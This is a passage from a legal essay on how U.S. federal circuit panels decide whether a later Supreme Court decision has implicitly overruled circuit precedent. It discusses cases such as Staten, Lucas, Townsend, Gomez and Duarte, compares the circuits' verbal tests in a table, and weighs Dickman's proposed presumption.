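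The two panels also disagreed about what the old rule was for. *Booker* ended the danger if the rule protected defendants from a fact that compels a long sentence, but not if it protected them from a long sentence that rests on a poorly proved fact. A judge who takes the Eighth Circuit's view could call the conflict clear, and one who takes Berzon's might think *Booker* casts no doubt on the rule. The choice of test would matter mainly to a judge who thinks *Booker* weakened the rule without destroying it.

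### How the Ninth Circuit's rule ended

For years afterwards, a prosecutor in Montana had to prove a fact like the one in Staten's case by clear and convincing evidence, while a prosecutor in neighboring North Dakota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, did not.

In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that one of the Guidelines was unconstitutionally vague. It also wrote that any due process expectation of a sentence within the Guidelines range had not survived *Booker*. Berzon had relied on the Court's silence about due process, which this statement ended. But in an unpublished ruling that November, the Ninth Circuit cited *Staten* in response to the government's request to abandon the higher standard.

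Judge Nelson read the same test differently. Concurring in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kelen Buchan* (2021), he wrote that the higher standard was clearly irreconcilable with *Beckles*, and that the en banc court should reverse it in any event because it was contrary to the law of every other circuit. The ruling he joined did not go that far, and another Ninth Circuit panel applied the higher standard again in 2022.

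The case that ended the rule concerned Francisco Lucas, who was on probation in California when police searched his phone and found pictures and videos of him, apparently at home with a gun. His two felony convictions barred him from possessing one, and he pleaded guilty. His sentence depended on whether the gun's magazine could hold more than 15 rounds, but nobody had recovered the magazine. The government's expert said it looked unusually long, but he could not rule out a modification limiting it to ten rounds without examining it. The defence expert largely agreed. The trial judge found clear and convincing evidence that the magazine could hold more than 15 rounds, which raised the advisory range from 33–41 months to 63–78. He imposed 57 months after an allowance for Lucas's difficult upbringing.

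A divided panel reversed in 2023 because it assumed the higher standard applied and thought the evidence fell short. The circuit reheard the case en banc and overruled *Staten* in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Ditches Heightened Standard of Proof at Sentencing* (2024) reported the ruling as unanimous. Chief Judge Murguia (2024), in *USA v. Lucas*, pointed out that the Third Circuit had abandoned *Kikumura*, the decision that inspired the rule, in 2007. She listed ten circuits that accepted a preponderance of the evidence, and she thought the Fifth Circuit did too. The case went back to the trial judge for a new sentencing under the lower standard.

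Murguia wrote that disagreement with other circuits does not by itself compel a change, and she did not say whether a panel could have made this change. She described a "growing tension" between the higher standard and what due process now requires, which suggests that a panel could not have. Under the wording that later panels had added to *Miller*, tension is not enough to free a panel from circuit precedent. The Eighth Circuit's looser wording had allowed a three-judge panel to reach the same result fifteen years earlier.

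### Suits against federal officers

The circuits also divided over damages suits against federal officers, where the wording of their tests predicts the results even less well. Section 1983, the statute in *Miller*, covers state officials, and Congress has passed no equivalent for federal ones. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court nevertheless let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages directly under the Constitution. Lower courts later allowed such suits, called Bivens claims, for other kinds of misconduct.

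The Supreme Court restricted Bivens claims in *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017). A judge must now ask whether a case differs "in a meaningful way" from earlier Bivens cases that the Supreme Court itself decided. If it does, the judge must look for "special factors", meaning reasons to hesitate before allowing a remedy that Congress has not provided. If there are any, the suit should not proceed. The Court did not mention the many circuit decisions that had already allowed other kinds of Bivens claims.

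In *Jacobs v. Alam* (2019), a plaintiff sued federal agents for excessive force, false arrest, malicious prosecution, fabricating evidence and conspiracy. The Sixth Circuit had already allowed Bivens claims for all of these. The panel acknowledged that without *Abbasi* the agents' appeal "would have no merit", but held that the circuit's precedents were not inconsistent with *Abbasi*. It followed them and did not look for special factors.

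The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion a year later in *Loumiet v. United States* (2020), a First Amendment retaliation case. The circuit had recognised such claims since the 1980s, and the trial judge had held that he could still rely on circuit precedent after *Abbasi*. The appeals panel held that *Abbasi* had "overtaken" those decisions, because only Supreme Court cases now count when a judge decides whether a claim is new. It then found special factors that weighed against allowing the claim and rejected it. A Third Circuit panel had treated its own precedents the same way in 2017.

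The D.C. Circuit's reading fits the words of *Abbasi* better. If a judge must compare the new case with the Supreme Court's decisions, a circuit precedent cannot show that a claim is not new, even if it is directly on point. The Sixth Circuit's result may still be defensible on its facts, because excessive force and false arrest are close to what happened in *Bivens*, unlike retaliation against speech. The two panels might therefore have reached different results even if both had used *Abbasi*'s method, but they disagreed about whether circuit precedent could replace that method. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment retaliation claim was not available.

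The Sixth Circuit's test is looser on paper than the D.C. Circuit's. The Sixth Circuit has said that an "inconsistent" Supreme Court decision is enough to displace circuit precedent, while a D.C. Circuit panel acting alone may drop a precedent only if later Supreme Court cases have "eviscerated" it. Yet in the two cases, the Sixth Circuit kept its precedent and the D.C. Circuit panel dropped its own.

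### The tests from strict to loose

Dickman collected the wording of the circuits' tests in 2020. The table orders them by how strong a conflict a panel must find before it may drop a circuit precedent on its own. The two ends follow his grouping, but the order in the middle is approximate because several circuits have said little about what their words mean. The table omits the Seventh Circuit because Dickman reports a procedure there but no verbal threshold.

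| Circuit | What the panel must find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh | The Supreme Court's decision must "directly conflict with, as opposed to merely weaken" the earlier holding | *INPROTSA v. Del Monte* (2019) |
| D.C. | Later Supreme Court cases have "eviscerated" the precedent | *Davis v. U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2013) |
| Ninth | The two decisions are "clearly irreconcilable" in theory or reasoning | *Miller v. Gammie* (2003), in use in 2026 |
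| Fifth | The Supreme Court's decision must "unequivocally overrule" the precedent, though it may do so implicitly | *United States v. Petras* (2018) |
| Fourth | Disputed: the Supreme Court must "directly contradict" the holding, or may overrule it "explicitly or implicitly" | *Taylor v. Grubbs* (2019); *United States v. Hill* (2015) |
| Tenth | The Supreme Court's decision "invalidates" the earlier analysis | *United States v. Shipp* (2009) |
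| Federal | An intervening decision has "overruled" the precedent, with no further guidance | *Deckers Corp. v. United States* (2014) |
| Sixth | An "inconsistent decision" of the Supreme Court, which must mandate a change | *Lindenberg v. Jackson National* (2018); *United States v. Camp* (2018) |
| Third | The precedent "conflicts with" a Supreme Court decision | *In re Krebs* (2008) |
| Second | The Supreme Court's decision "casts doubt on" the precedent, and there is some conflict or inconsistency | *Union of Needletrades v. INS* (2003); *Deem v. DiMella-Deem* (2019) |
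| Eighth | The Supreme Court's decision "undermines or casts doubt on" the precedent | *United States v. Villareal-Amarillas* (2009) |
| First | Even authority that binds no one, if it is "compelling" | *AER Advisors v. Fidelity* (2019) |

The Ninth Circuit's entry is current as of 2026, when one of its panels abandoned the circuit's position that the California offence of injuring a spouse or partner is always a crime of violence under federal law. The panel found that position clearly irreconcilable with the Supreme Court's decision in *Borden v. United States* (2021) together with the circuit's own 2026 en banc ruling, both of which require more than recklessness in the use of force. The other entries rest on decisions that Dickman quotes, none later than 2019, and those circuits may have refined their wording since.

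Other circuits' results also don't always match the wording of their tests. The Fifth Circuit's "unequivocally" sounds strict, but in *Gahagan v. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2018) a panel dropped a precedent because of a Supreme Court decision about a different statute. The precedent let lawyers who represented themselves recover fees in suits for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court had since refused such fees in civil rights cases. The panel noted that a decision on one statute sometimes overrules precedent on another and sometimes does not, which gives little guidance. The deciding factor was that every other circuit to consider the question had applied the Supreme Court's rule to records suits, so keeping the precedent would have left the Fifth Circuit alone.

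A Fourth Circuit panel kept its precedent in *Taylor v. Grubbs* (2019), though the conflict there looks closer. Federal law lets poor prisoners sue without paying court fees in advance, but it withdraws the privilege after three of their suits have been dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient. The circuit had held in 2012 that a prisoner could still appeal the third dismissal without prepaying. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Coleman v. Tollefson* that a prisoner who is appealing a third dismissal cannot file further suits without prepaying, because the statute counts the dismissal and not the later decision affirming it. If so, the third dismissal already counts when the prisoner appeals it. But the Court had expressly left open whether the prisoner could bring that appeal without prepaying. The panel majority thought one reason for the old rule still applied, namely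 that without it an appeals court might never review the third dismissal. Judge Richardson warned in dissent that a court that waits for the Supreme Court to decide a case with essentially the same facts may keep repeating its errors for decades.

The First Circuit's exception differs in kind from the other tests because it covers cases in which no higher court has spoken. A panel may abandon precedent if later authority, though not controlling, offers a sound reason to believe that the earlier panel "would change its collective mind". Even a state court's view of federal law can qualify. In *AER Advisors* the panel considered one decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court and two from Texas appeals courts, and found them unpersuasive. The court describes successful uses of the exception as "exceedingly infrequent". They are not implied overrulings, since nobody with authority over the circuit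 has contradicted the precedent.

### Asking the other judges

Several circuits avoid much of this argument over wording by having the panel send its draft opinion to the other judges and ask whether the precedent is still binding.

In the D.C. Circuit, a panel can overrule a precedent without a full en banc hearing by using an Irons footnote, named after *Irons v. Diamond* (1981). The court's written policy of 1996 allows this when a question does not justify the heavy burden of a full hearing. For example, the panel may be convinced that a precedent is clearly wrong because of an intervening Supreme Court decision or "the combined weight of authority from other circuits". Every active judge who has not withdrawn from the case must agree, and they must make up a majority of all the active judges. The panel then overrules the precedent in a published opinion and records the court's consent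 in a footnote. The Tenth Circuit has a similar practice that requires authorisation from all its active judges. The First and Second Circuits have also used one, though the First has said that it should do so "sparingly and with extreme caution".

The Seventh Circuit's Rule 40(e) requires a panel to circulate any opinion that would overrule a decision of the court or create a conflict with another circuit. The panel may then publish the opinion unless a majority of the active judges votes to rehear the case en banc. Under the Irons policy, by contrast, one objection is enough to save the precedent. Dickman cites a 2009 study by Amy Sloan, which found that circuits other than the First, Second, Seventh, Tenth and D.C. Circuits rarely use such procedures, even when they have them.

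A procedure like the Irons policy might have let the Ninth Circuit deal with *Staten* much earlier. Berzon's ruling that *Booker* had not displaced the higher standard was itself circuit precedent, so later panels could not reconsider the point until the Supreme Court decided something new, which it first did in *Beckles* in 2017. Yet by the end of 2009, six other circuits had accepted the ordinary standard in decisions that Murguia later cited. The Irons policy lets a panel act on such agreement even if the Supreme Court has been silent, but a Ninth Circuit panel could only ask for a full rehearing.

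Circulation has drawbacks. The judges who consent have read a draft, and perhaps the briefs, but they have not heard oral argument, and the losing party may not know that the precedent was at risk. Because consent must be unanimous, the most cautious judge can block the overruling. In a large circuit, unanimity may be harder to obtain than the majority vote needed for en banc review, so circulation would seldom be quicker there.

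### Dickman's presumption

Dickman objects that each circuit applies one threshold to every case, whatever the case is about. He proposes that a panel start with a presumption in favour of dropping an undermined precedent, then strengthen or weaken that presumption according to the circumstances. As in his baseball example, the presumption would apply only if the panel would follow the Supreme Court's lead if the circuit had never ruled.

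His main argument is uniformity. Suppose one circuit has held that the antitrust laws cover baseball and another that they do not, and the Supreme Court then applies them to boxing. If the circuit that exempted baseball changes its position, the disagreement ends without another Supreme Court case. The presumption would also let the Supreme Court control the breadth of its own decisions. Justices who want a narrow ruling can say so, as they sometimes do in a footnote. But if a circuit keeps every precedent the Court has not directly overruled, even an opinion the justices meant broadly will have a narrow effect there.

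Dickman makes a more cautious argument about accuracy. He calculates that an active circuit judge took part in about 365 decisions in 2018. The Supreme Court issued 72 opinions in its 2018 term, so the justices have more time for each case. They also usually have better briefs and the work of several lower courts to draw on. He admits that nobody can prove the Supreme Court decides cases more accurately, and he does not rely on the point. He is not very worried about fairness between litigants. He thinks a party who loses because the Supreme Court has since changed the law is in the same position as one who loses because Congress has amended a statute.

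The best reason for keeping a precedent is that people have relied on it, and his evidence on this is weak. He argues that few people know what the circuits have decided, and cites the fact that Congress responded to only 187 of their decisions between 1990 and 1998. But Congress may leave a decision alone because it has no interest in the subject, and a company's lawyers have far stronger reasons to read circuit opinions than legislators do. His point about large companies is better. Walmart is based in Arkansas, in the Eighth Circuit, but it operates in every judicial district and plaintiffs can sue it in any of them, so an Eighth Circuit precedent gives it limited protection.

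He also argues that keeping a doubtful precedent gives little certainty. The baseball club in his example can win before one panel and still not know whether the next panel will confine the exemption to its exact facts, or whether the full court will take the case. If panels openly favoured the Supreme Court's more recent reasoning, the club would at least know that its exemption had ended.

Dickman thinks the presumption should be stronger when the Supreme Court has overruled or cut back one of its own decisions that the circuit precedent was built on. In 1946 the Court read judges' power to order remedies very broadly. The Seventh Circuit relied indirectly on that approach in 1989, when it let judges order companies to repay customers under a section of the Federal Trade Commission Act that mentions only injunctions and restraining orders. In 1996 the Court became much less willing to find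 remedies that Congress had not written down, and a Seventh Circuit panel therefore dropped the 1989 precedent in *FTC v. Credit Bureau Center* (2019). If circuits kept such precedents, Dickman argues, the Supreme Court would have to overrule its old decision again in every field where the circuits had applied it.

Agreement among the other circuits should also count. If they have already applied the Supreme Court's decision to the same question, as in *Gahagan*, a panel has more reason to do the same. Dickman gives the most weight to a circuit that had to abandon its own precedent to do so. If the other circuits agree that the decision has no bearing on the question, or are divided about it, the presumption should disappear.

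It should also weaken or disappear where people have actually relied on the precedent and the change would upset that reliance. Police officers work within one circuit and learn its rules on searches, and the Supreme Court expects them to. Contracts and property raise the same concern, but only when the new rule forbids what the old one allowed. If a court first allowed patent owners to collect royalties after a patent expires and later forbade it, the change would upset a great many contracts, while the opposite change would not cause any existing contract to fail.

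### The stability objection

Jackson started from the opposite default, that circuit precedent survives unless expressly overruled. He relied on the Supreme Court's explanation that en banc courts exist to let a majority of a circuit's judges control its law and keep it uniform. A panel that drops a precedent takes that control away from the majority, and because en banc courts rarely sit, the full court will seldom review the panel's decision. He compared Judge O'Scannlain's "room for doubt" standard to summary judgment, where a judge may end a case without trial only if there is nothing left to try. He thought a panel would hesitate to drop a precedent if it had to declare that no reasonable argument for it remained.

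Under that standard, the results in this section would probably have been more similar. *Staten* would have stood because Berzon had a reasonable argument, and the Eighth Circuit's exception would have survived *Booker* for the same reason. The circuits would have agreed for longer on a standard of proof that they all eventually rejected.

Dickman concedes part of the objection, writing that judges are unlikely to give up their vote on circuit law merely because the Supreme Court has addressed a related issue. He therefore proposes that a panel could apply the presumption on its own when the contradiction is fairly clear, as in the baseball example. When the Supreme Court has only called a precedent into question, as in *Taylor*, all the active judges would take part through something like an Irons footnote, preferably without requiring unanimity. Precedents that courts cite constantly might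 also go to all the judges.

The panel must still decide which cases are clear, and Dickman admits that this recreates the line-drawing problem that the circuits already have. He answers that the panel would at least be arguing about the right thing, its own power to drop a precedent, and would no longer have to claim that the Supreme Court had already overruled it. That would be more candid than the Ninth Circuit's formula, under which a panel treats as overruled a precedent that the Supreme Court may never have considered. But under Dickman's presumption, judges who want to keep a precedent that is merely undermined would need a majority to rehear the case en banc, whereas in the Ninth Circuit today the judges who want to drop it need that majority.

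## What a strict test protects and what it costs

A panel that asks whether a later Supreme Court decision has displaced its circuit's precedent can err by dropping a precedent that still stands or by keeping one that no longer does. If a circuit lets its panels act only on a sharp conflict, they will seldom drop a valid precedent, but they will keep some invalid ones. Under a looser test, panels will keep fewer invalid precedents but drop more valid ones.

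Judges usually cannot tell at the time which mistake they are risking. The answer becomes clearer when a court with more authority settles the question, as happened with a seaman's claim for punitive damages in the Eleventh Circuit and a rule about late objections in the Ninth.

### An injured seaman and a 1987 precedent

Edgar Townsend worked on a tug, the *Thomas*. He said that in July 2005 he slipped, landed on the steel deck and injured his shoulder. When a seaman falls ill or gets hurt while serving on a ship, maritime law obliges his employer to provide "maintenance and cure", which means medical care, a living allowance and wages. Judges created this duty long before Congress legislated on seamen's injuries, and it does not depend on fault. According to Townsend, his employers told him they would not pay. They asked a federal judge in Florida to declare what they owed. Two days later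 Townsend sued them, seeking punitive damages as well, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant.

The judge refused to strike that request. An Eleventh Circuit panel had held in *Hines v. J.A. LaPorte* (1987) that a seaman can recover punitive damages from an employer who arbitrarily and willfully refuses maintenance and cure. The employers argued that the Supreme Court had abrogated *Hines* in *Miles v. Apex Marine Corp.* (1990), but the judge concluded that *Hines* still bound him. He allowed an immediate appeal, which led to the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Atlantic Sounding Co. v. Townsend* (2007).

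The *Hines* panel took much of its reasoning from earlier decisions. It started with a 1962 Supreme Court decision that let a seaman recover his lawyers' fees from a shipowner who had willfully defaulted, though the panel conceded that those fees might have been compensation rather than punishment. It also relied on *Merry Shipping* (1981), which allowed punitive damages for a shipowner's willful misconduct in a suit over a death. The Fifth Circuit had already extended *Merry Shipping* to maintenance and cure, and the panel did the same.

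In *Miles*, which also involved a death, the Supreme Court held that a seaman's survivors could not recover for "loss of society", meaning the loss of his companionship, under general maritime law, which is judge-made. Two statutes, the Jones Act and the Death on the High Seas Act, already covered the deaths of seamen, and both limited survivors to their financial losses. The Court reasoned that judges should not be more generous than Congress had been, and it wanted the same rule to apply whichever law the survivors sued under.

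Townsend's employers wanted to extend that reasoning to injuries. They argued that a seaman could not get punitive damages under the Jones Act because those damages do not make up for a financial loss. If maritime remedies had to be uniform, they argued, he could not get them for unpaid maintenance and cure either.

Chief Judge Edmondson, writing for the panel, did not decide whether this argument was correct. In the Eleventh Circuit, a panel may depart from an earlier panel's decision only if the holding of an intervening Supreme Court decision is "clearly on point". The Court in *Miles* had decided nothing about maintenance and cure or about punitive damages, so the employers were relying on its reasoning. Edmondson wrote that a clash of reasoning is "no basis for a panel to depart from our prior decision". Under *Miller v. Gammie*, by contrast, a clear clash of reasoning can be enough.

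Edmondson was following the circuit's usual practice. Earlier in 2007, in *Main Drug v. Aetna*, a panel considered a Supreme Court ruling that the time limit in one rule of criminal procedure was not jurisdictional, meaning that it did not limit the court's power to hear the matter. The panel still followed circuit precedents that treated an appellate rule's requirements as jurisdictional, because the Supreme Court had not been asked about that rule.

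### Why the panel held back

Judge Carnes joined the opinion and wrote separately that if panels did not follow one another's decisions, every sitting of the court would be "a series of do-overs". He thought the rule made the law predictable and kept the peace among the judges. He also admitted that the court might have decided *Hines* differently if *Miles* had existed at the time, which comes close to calling *Hines* undermined in Dickman's sense.

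He was less absolute than Edmondson. He left open the broader question of whether a panel may ever drop a holding because of the Supreme Court's reasoning on a different issue, since he thought this case did not require an answer. Courts had split over whether *Miles* ruled out punitive damages for maintenance and cure, and he cited six decisions holding that it did not and five holding that it did. He wrote that where reasonable judges can disagree about whether the Supreme Court has compelled a new answer, a panel should follow its precedent, and the full court can rehear the case if it wants to reconsider the issue. This resembles the "room for doubt" standard that Judge O'Scannlain proposed in the Ninth Circuit.

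One of the five decisions on the other side came from a federal trial judge in Georgia, in the Eleventh Circuit. In 2001 he held that seamen could not get punitive damages for unpaid maintenance and cure, although *Hines* was then binding in his court.

In June 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for Townsend by five votes to four. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that courts had awarded punitive damages and enforced maintenance and cure before the Jones Act, and that Congress had taken away neither. He considered *Miles* still sound, but said it concerned wrongful death, a claim that general maritime law had not recognised until after Congress legislated. Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, thought the approach in *Miles* did apply and led to the result the employers sought.

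So *Hines* had been good law all along, and a panel that dropped it in 2007 would have made a mistake. The ruling is weaker evidence about whether the panel's method was right. Edmondson had declined to work out where the reasoning of *Miles* led, and the justices later divided almost evenly over it. If one justice in the majority had voted the other way, the Supreme Court would have reversed the panel, even though the panel had done what its circuit's rule required. In *Rodriguez de Quijas*, by contrast, the Supreme Court rebuked the Fifth Circuit for acting on a correct prediction.

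The close vote supports Carnes's reason for caution. When the argument for displacing a precedent can win or lose by one vote, a three-judge panel that acts on it has a substantial chance of being wrong, and its decision binds the whole circuit.

The Fifth Circuit made the mistake that the Eleventh avoided. In 1994, a Fifth Circuit panel in *Guevara v. Maritime Overseas Corp.* kept the circuit's rule allowing punitive damages, for much the same reason as Edmondson. In 1995, the en banc court relied on *Miles* to overrule that precedent. For the next fourteen years, an employer who willfully refused to pay an injured seaman risked punitive damages in Florida but not in Louisiana. The Fifth Circuit panel was as restrained as the Eleventh's, but its restraint did not protect seamen from the full court's mistake. A strict test for panels controls which judges may abandon a precedent, but it does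 not make them better at reading Supreme Court decisions.

### Plain-error review and the Ninth Circuit's exception

The Ninth Circuit's case shows the opposite mistake. In a criminal trial, lawyers are supposed to object when the judge makes an error, so that the judge can correct it. If they do not, Rule 52(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure still allows an appeals court to consider "a plain error that affects substantial rights". Under this plain-error review, the defendant must show that the judge made an error, that the error is plain and that it affected his substantial rights, which usually means a reasonable probability that the outcome would otherwise have been different. Even then, the appeals court may correct the error only if it seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. If the defendant did object, the appeals court reviews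 a question of law de novo, which means it decides the question without deferring to the trial judge. This is much better for the defendant.

In 1978, in *United States v. Patrin*, the Ninth Circuit relied on several non-criminal cases to create an exception that let it review a late argument if the argument raised only a question of law and did not depend on the trial record. The judges did not mention Rule 52(b). By the early 1990s the circuit treated these "pure questions of law" as a separate category and reviewed them de novo, as long as the delay had not prejudiced the other side.

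The Supreme Court never ruled on this exception, but it kept rejecting others.

| Year | Supreme Court decision | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *Johnson v. United States* | Plain-error review applies even if nearly every circuit had already rejected the defendant's argument |
| 1999 | *Jones v. United States* | The Federal Death Penalty Act creates no exception to Rule 52(b) |
| 2002 | *United States v. Vonn* | A defendant who did not object to a mistake in taking his guilty plea must satisfy the plain-error rule |
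| 2009 | *Puckett v. United States* | The same rule covers a late claim that the government broke a plea agreement, as it does "all others" |
| 2020 | *Davis v. United States* | An appeals court may not refuse all review of certain late factual arguments |
| 2021 | *Greer v. United States* | There is no exception for a defendant who thought an objection would be futile |

The exception ended on 13 January 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, sitting en banc, overruled it in *USA v. Gomez* (2026). Judge Holly Thomas said that *Jones*, *Vonn* and *Puckett* should have ended it, and that after *Puckett* the point "should arguably have been beyond debate". All eleven judges agreed on this part of the ruling. The other eleven regional circuits already reviewed pure questions of law for plain error.

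The exception therefore outlived *Jones*, the first contrary ruling on Thomas's list, by about 26 years, though the figure depends on which decision one counts from. In *Jones* the Court rejected an exception based on one particular statute, so a panel in 2000 could plausibly have kept the Ninth Circuit's rule. *Puckett* is harder to distinguish, and the exception lasted almost seventeen years after it. One could also start earlier, because the Court in *Johnson* had refused in 1997 to create an exception "out of whole cloth", a phrase that Thomas borrowed to describe what her own court had done.

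### What the panels did in the meantime

Most of the panels Thomas described either applied the exception or noticed the problem and left it unresolved. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Yijun Zhou* (2016), Judge Graber wrote a concurrence to her own majority opinion, urging the full court to abolish the exception. Her proposal had no effect for almost ten years, and panels kept using the exception in 2018, 2019 and 2023.

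In 2022 an en banc court could have overruled the exception but left it in place in a footnote to *United States v. Begay*. The government had not asked the court to reconsider it, and the result would have been the same under either standard. In 2023 a panel remarked that both the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court had called the exception into question.

One panel did test it in the case of Jesus Gomez, who had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine. The trial judge counted his earlier California conviction for assault with a deadly weapon as a "crime of violence", which made him a career offender under the Sentencing Guidelines and raised his advisory range from 130–162 months to 262–327. The judge imposed 188 months. Gomez's lawyer did not challenge the classification until the appeal, and the government argued that *Davis* and *Greer* had implicitly overruled the exception that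 would have let Gomez raise the challenge then on favourable terms.

In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Gomez* (2024), Judge Desai applied the "clearly irreconcilable" test and kept the exception. She reasoned that *Davis* was about factual arguments, while the exception covers only legal ones. The Supreme Court relied in *Greer* on the text of a neighbouring rule and on its own earlier cases, and the government did not identify any similar conflict here. She thought there might be "some tension" between *Greer* and the exception, which is not enough under *Lair*.

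Desai had one more reason, based on *United States v. Eckford* (2023), which the Ninth Circuit decided after both *Davis* and *Greer*. The parties disagreed about whether the defendant had objected in time, and the panel avoided the dispute by using the exception. Desai concluded that because the circuit had gone on applying the exception, *Davis* and *Greer* no longer counted as "intervening" decisions. On that reasoning, every routine use of an old rule makes the rule harder to challenge with any Supreme Court decision issued before that use. This is questionable, because a court does not usually settle a point it never considered, and from Desai's description the *Eckford* panel had not compared the exception with *Greer*.

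The government had not relied on *Puckett*, which the en banc court later treated as the strongest authority. Thomas named no earlier panel that had ruled on whether the exception survived *Puckett*. In seventeen years, the circuit's judges had apparently considered only once whether later higher-court decisions overruled the exception, and they examined two of the less obvious decisions.

Thomas had been on the 2024 panel and had joined Desai's opinion. Her two votes are consistent, because an en banc court can overrule a precedent that a panel must follow. The exception also conflicted with the text of Rule 52, which had hardly changed since 1944, so *Patrin*, like *Babcock* on one reading, was perhaps an ordinary error for the full court to correct. But if Thomas was right that *Puckett* should have put the matter beyond debate, later panels could have dropped the exception under *Miller*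 without waiting for a rehearing. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Overturns Exception to Criminal Plain Error Review* (2026) reported that the court had found it should have abandoned the exception long before.

### Who paid for the delay

The exception mostly helped defendants. While it lasted, the government had to defend rulings nobody had objected to at the time, and some trial judges had to resentence people because of mistakes they never had a chance to correct. A defendant in Nevada could get de novo review of a late legal argument when a defendant in Utah, in the Tenth Circuit, could not. It is unclear how often this changed a sentence, because some late arguments would also have succeeded as plain error.

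The correction hurt Gomez. The en banc court agreed with him that California assault is not a crime of violence. In *Borden* (2021) the Supreme Court had excluded crimes that a person can commit recklessly, by consciously disregarding a risk, and in California a person can commit assault without being aware of any risk. But without the exception Gomez also had to show that the trial judge's error was plain. The court called the question "close and difficult", decided the error was not plain and left his sentence in place. The sentence is 26 months above the top of the range that would have applied without the error, although the judge might have imposed it anyway.

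Burns (2026), in *Gomez v. United States of America*, argued that this reasoning protects a court's errors because the court has made them before. Burns is Gomez's lawyer and was asking the Supreme Court to take the case, so one expects him to put it strongly, but he has a point. The en banc court's main evidence that the question was difficult was that the Ninth Circuit had kept relying on its old assault precedents after *Borden*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

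The ruling on plainness also casts doubt on the other half of the 2024 decision. Desai's panel had stopped following the circuit's assault precedents because it found them clearly irreconcilable with *Borden*. The en banc court agreed they were wrong, but if the question was close, the conflict can hardly have been clear. Judge Collins, concurring, thought *Borden* did not conflict with those precedents at all. Burns pointed out that a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision treats a finding of clear irreconcilability as enough to make an error plain, and he considers the two standards effectively identical. If he is right, the 2024 panel probably misapplied *Miller* twice, because it kept an exception it could have dropped and rejected precedents it should have left for the full court to overrule.

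The en banc ruling has since made other corrections easier. In *USA v. Lopez* (2026), a Ninth Circuit panel abandoned the circuit's position on injuring a spouse about six months after *Gomez* and five years after *Borden*.

### Two cases and the rate of error

*Townsend* and *Gomez* show that both mistakes happen and roughly how long each can last, but not how often panels make them. Both cases are included here because a court with more authority eventually answered the question, which doesn't happen in most disputes over an undermined precedent. The Supreme Court also tends to choose questions on which the circuits disagree, so the cases it settles are probably harder than the typical case. A panel's record on those questions would understate its reliability.

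Wrongly dropped precedents are also easier to find than wrongly kept ones. A panel that drops a precedent has to say so and explain why, and the losing party has an obvious reason to ask for a rehearing. But a panel may keep a precedent without ever mentioning the conflict, as often happened with the plain-error exception. Counting only the opinions that discuss implied overruling would therefore miss many wrongly kept precedents and make a strict test look better than it should.

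The answers in the two cases also have different authority. In 2009 the Supreme Court was interpreting its own decision in *Miles*, whereas in 2026 the Ninth Circuit was criticising its own past practice. The Supreme Court decided nothing about the exception when it declined to hear *Gomez*.

To estimate the rates, a researcher would need to collect every case in which a party argued that a later decision had displaced a circuit precedent, including those where the panel did not respond to the argument. The researcher would then follow each question for perhaps twenty years to see whether a higher court or the full circuit answered it. *Gomez* suggests that even that might be too short.

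## United States v. Duarte: felons' gun rights after Bruen

In *United States v. Duarte*, Ninth Circuit judges had to decide whether their court's precedent on felons' gun rights still bound them after *Bruen*, in which the Supreme Court replaced the method courts must use in every gun-rights case. A three-judge panel split over this in 2024. A year later, the en banc court kept the old result, on grounds that left much of that question open.

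### The ban and the precedent that upheld it

Section 922(g)(1) of the federal criminal code bars a person from possessing a gun after a conviction for almost any crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The crime need not be violent, and the ban applies even if the judge imposed a sentence of a year or less. A pardon or expungement lifts the ban, and certain business offences do not trigger it. Felons can in theory apply to recover their gun rights, but Congress has repeatedly barred the Attorney General from spending money on the applications. Scholars estimate that 19 to 24 million Americans have a felony conviction.

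The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this right belongs to individuals, whether or not they serve in a militia. It added that its opinion did not cast doubt on the "longstanding prohibitions" on gun possession by felons and the mentally ill, and a footnote called such laws "presumptively lawful". The Court gave no historical support for these prohibitions, saying it could do so when a case required it.

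Two years later the Ninth Circuit decided *United States v. Vongxay* (2010). Police had found a gun outside a nightclub on Vongxay, who had two earlier convictions for burgling cars and one for drug possession. The panel upheld the ban as applied to him. It followed *United States v. Younger* (2005), an earlier circuit decision with the same result, while admitting that *Heller* had rejected *Younger*'s reasoning that individuals have no Second Amendment right at all. It drew support from two Fifth Circuit decisions that had upheld gun restrictions even though that circuit already recognised an individual right. It read the assurance in *Heller* to mean that felons are "categorically different" from the people who hold the right. It also cited scholars who thought the founders had reserved the right for virtuous citizens, but conceded that historians had not settled the point.

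A later Ninth Circuit panel followed *Vongxay* in 2016 and said in the same opinion that there were good reasons to doubt it.

### What Bruen changed

After *Heller*, the courts of appeals settled on a two-step approach. A judge first asked whether a gun law affected conduct that the Second Amendment historically protected. If it did, the judge applied means-end scrutiny, weighing the law's purpose against the burden it imposed and reviewing more strictly those laws that came close to the core of the right.

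In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (June 2022), a challenge to New York's limits on carrying handguns in public, the Supreme Court rejected the second step as "one step too many". Judges must now ask whether the Second Amendment's text covers what the person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, usually by pointing to older laws that burdened the right in a comparable way and for a comparable reason.

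Steven Duarte's case was already on appeal when the Supreme Court decided *Bruen*. In March 2020 he was a passenger in a car that ran a stop sign in Inglewood, California. When the police turned on their lights, he threw a pistol out of the window, and officers found a magazine in the car that fitted it. He had five earlier convictions, for vandalism, possessing a gun as a felon, a drug offence and twice evading the police, and the government conceded that none was violent. A jury convicted him under the federal ban on felons possessing guns, and the judge sentenced him to 51 months in prison. He had not raised the Second Amendment at trial, where *Vongxay* would have defeated the argument, but he raised it in his opening appeal brief, seven months after *Bruen*.

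### The panel majority: the old result falls with its reasons

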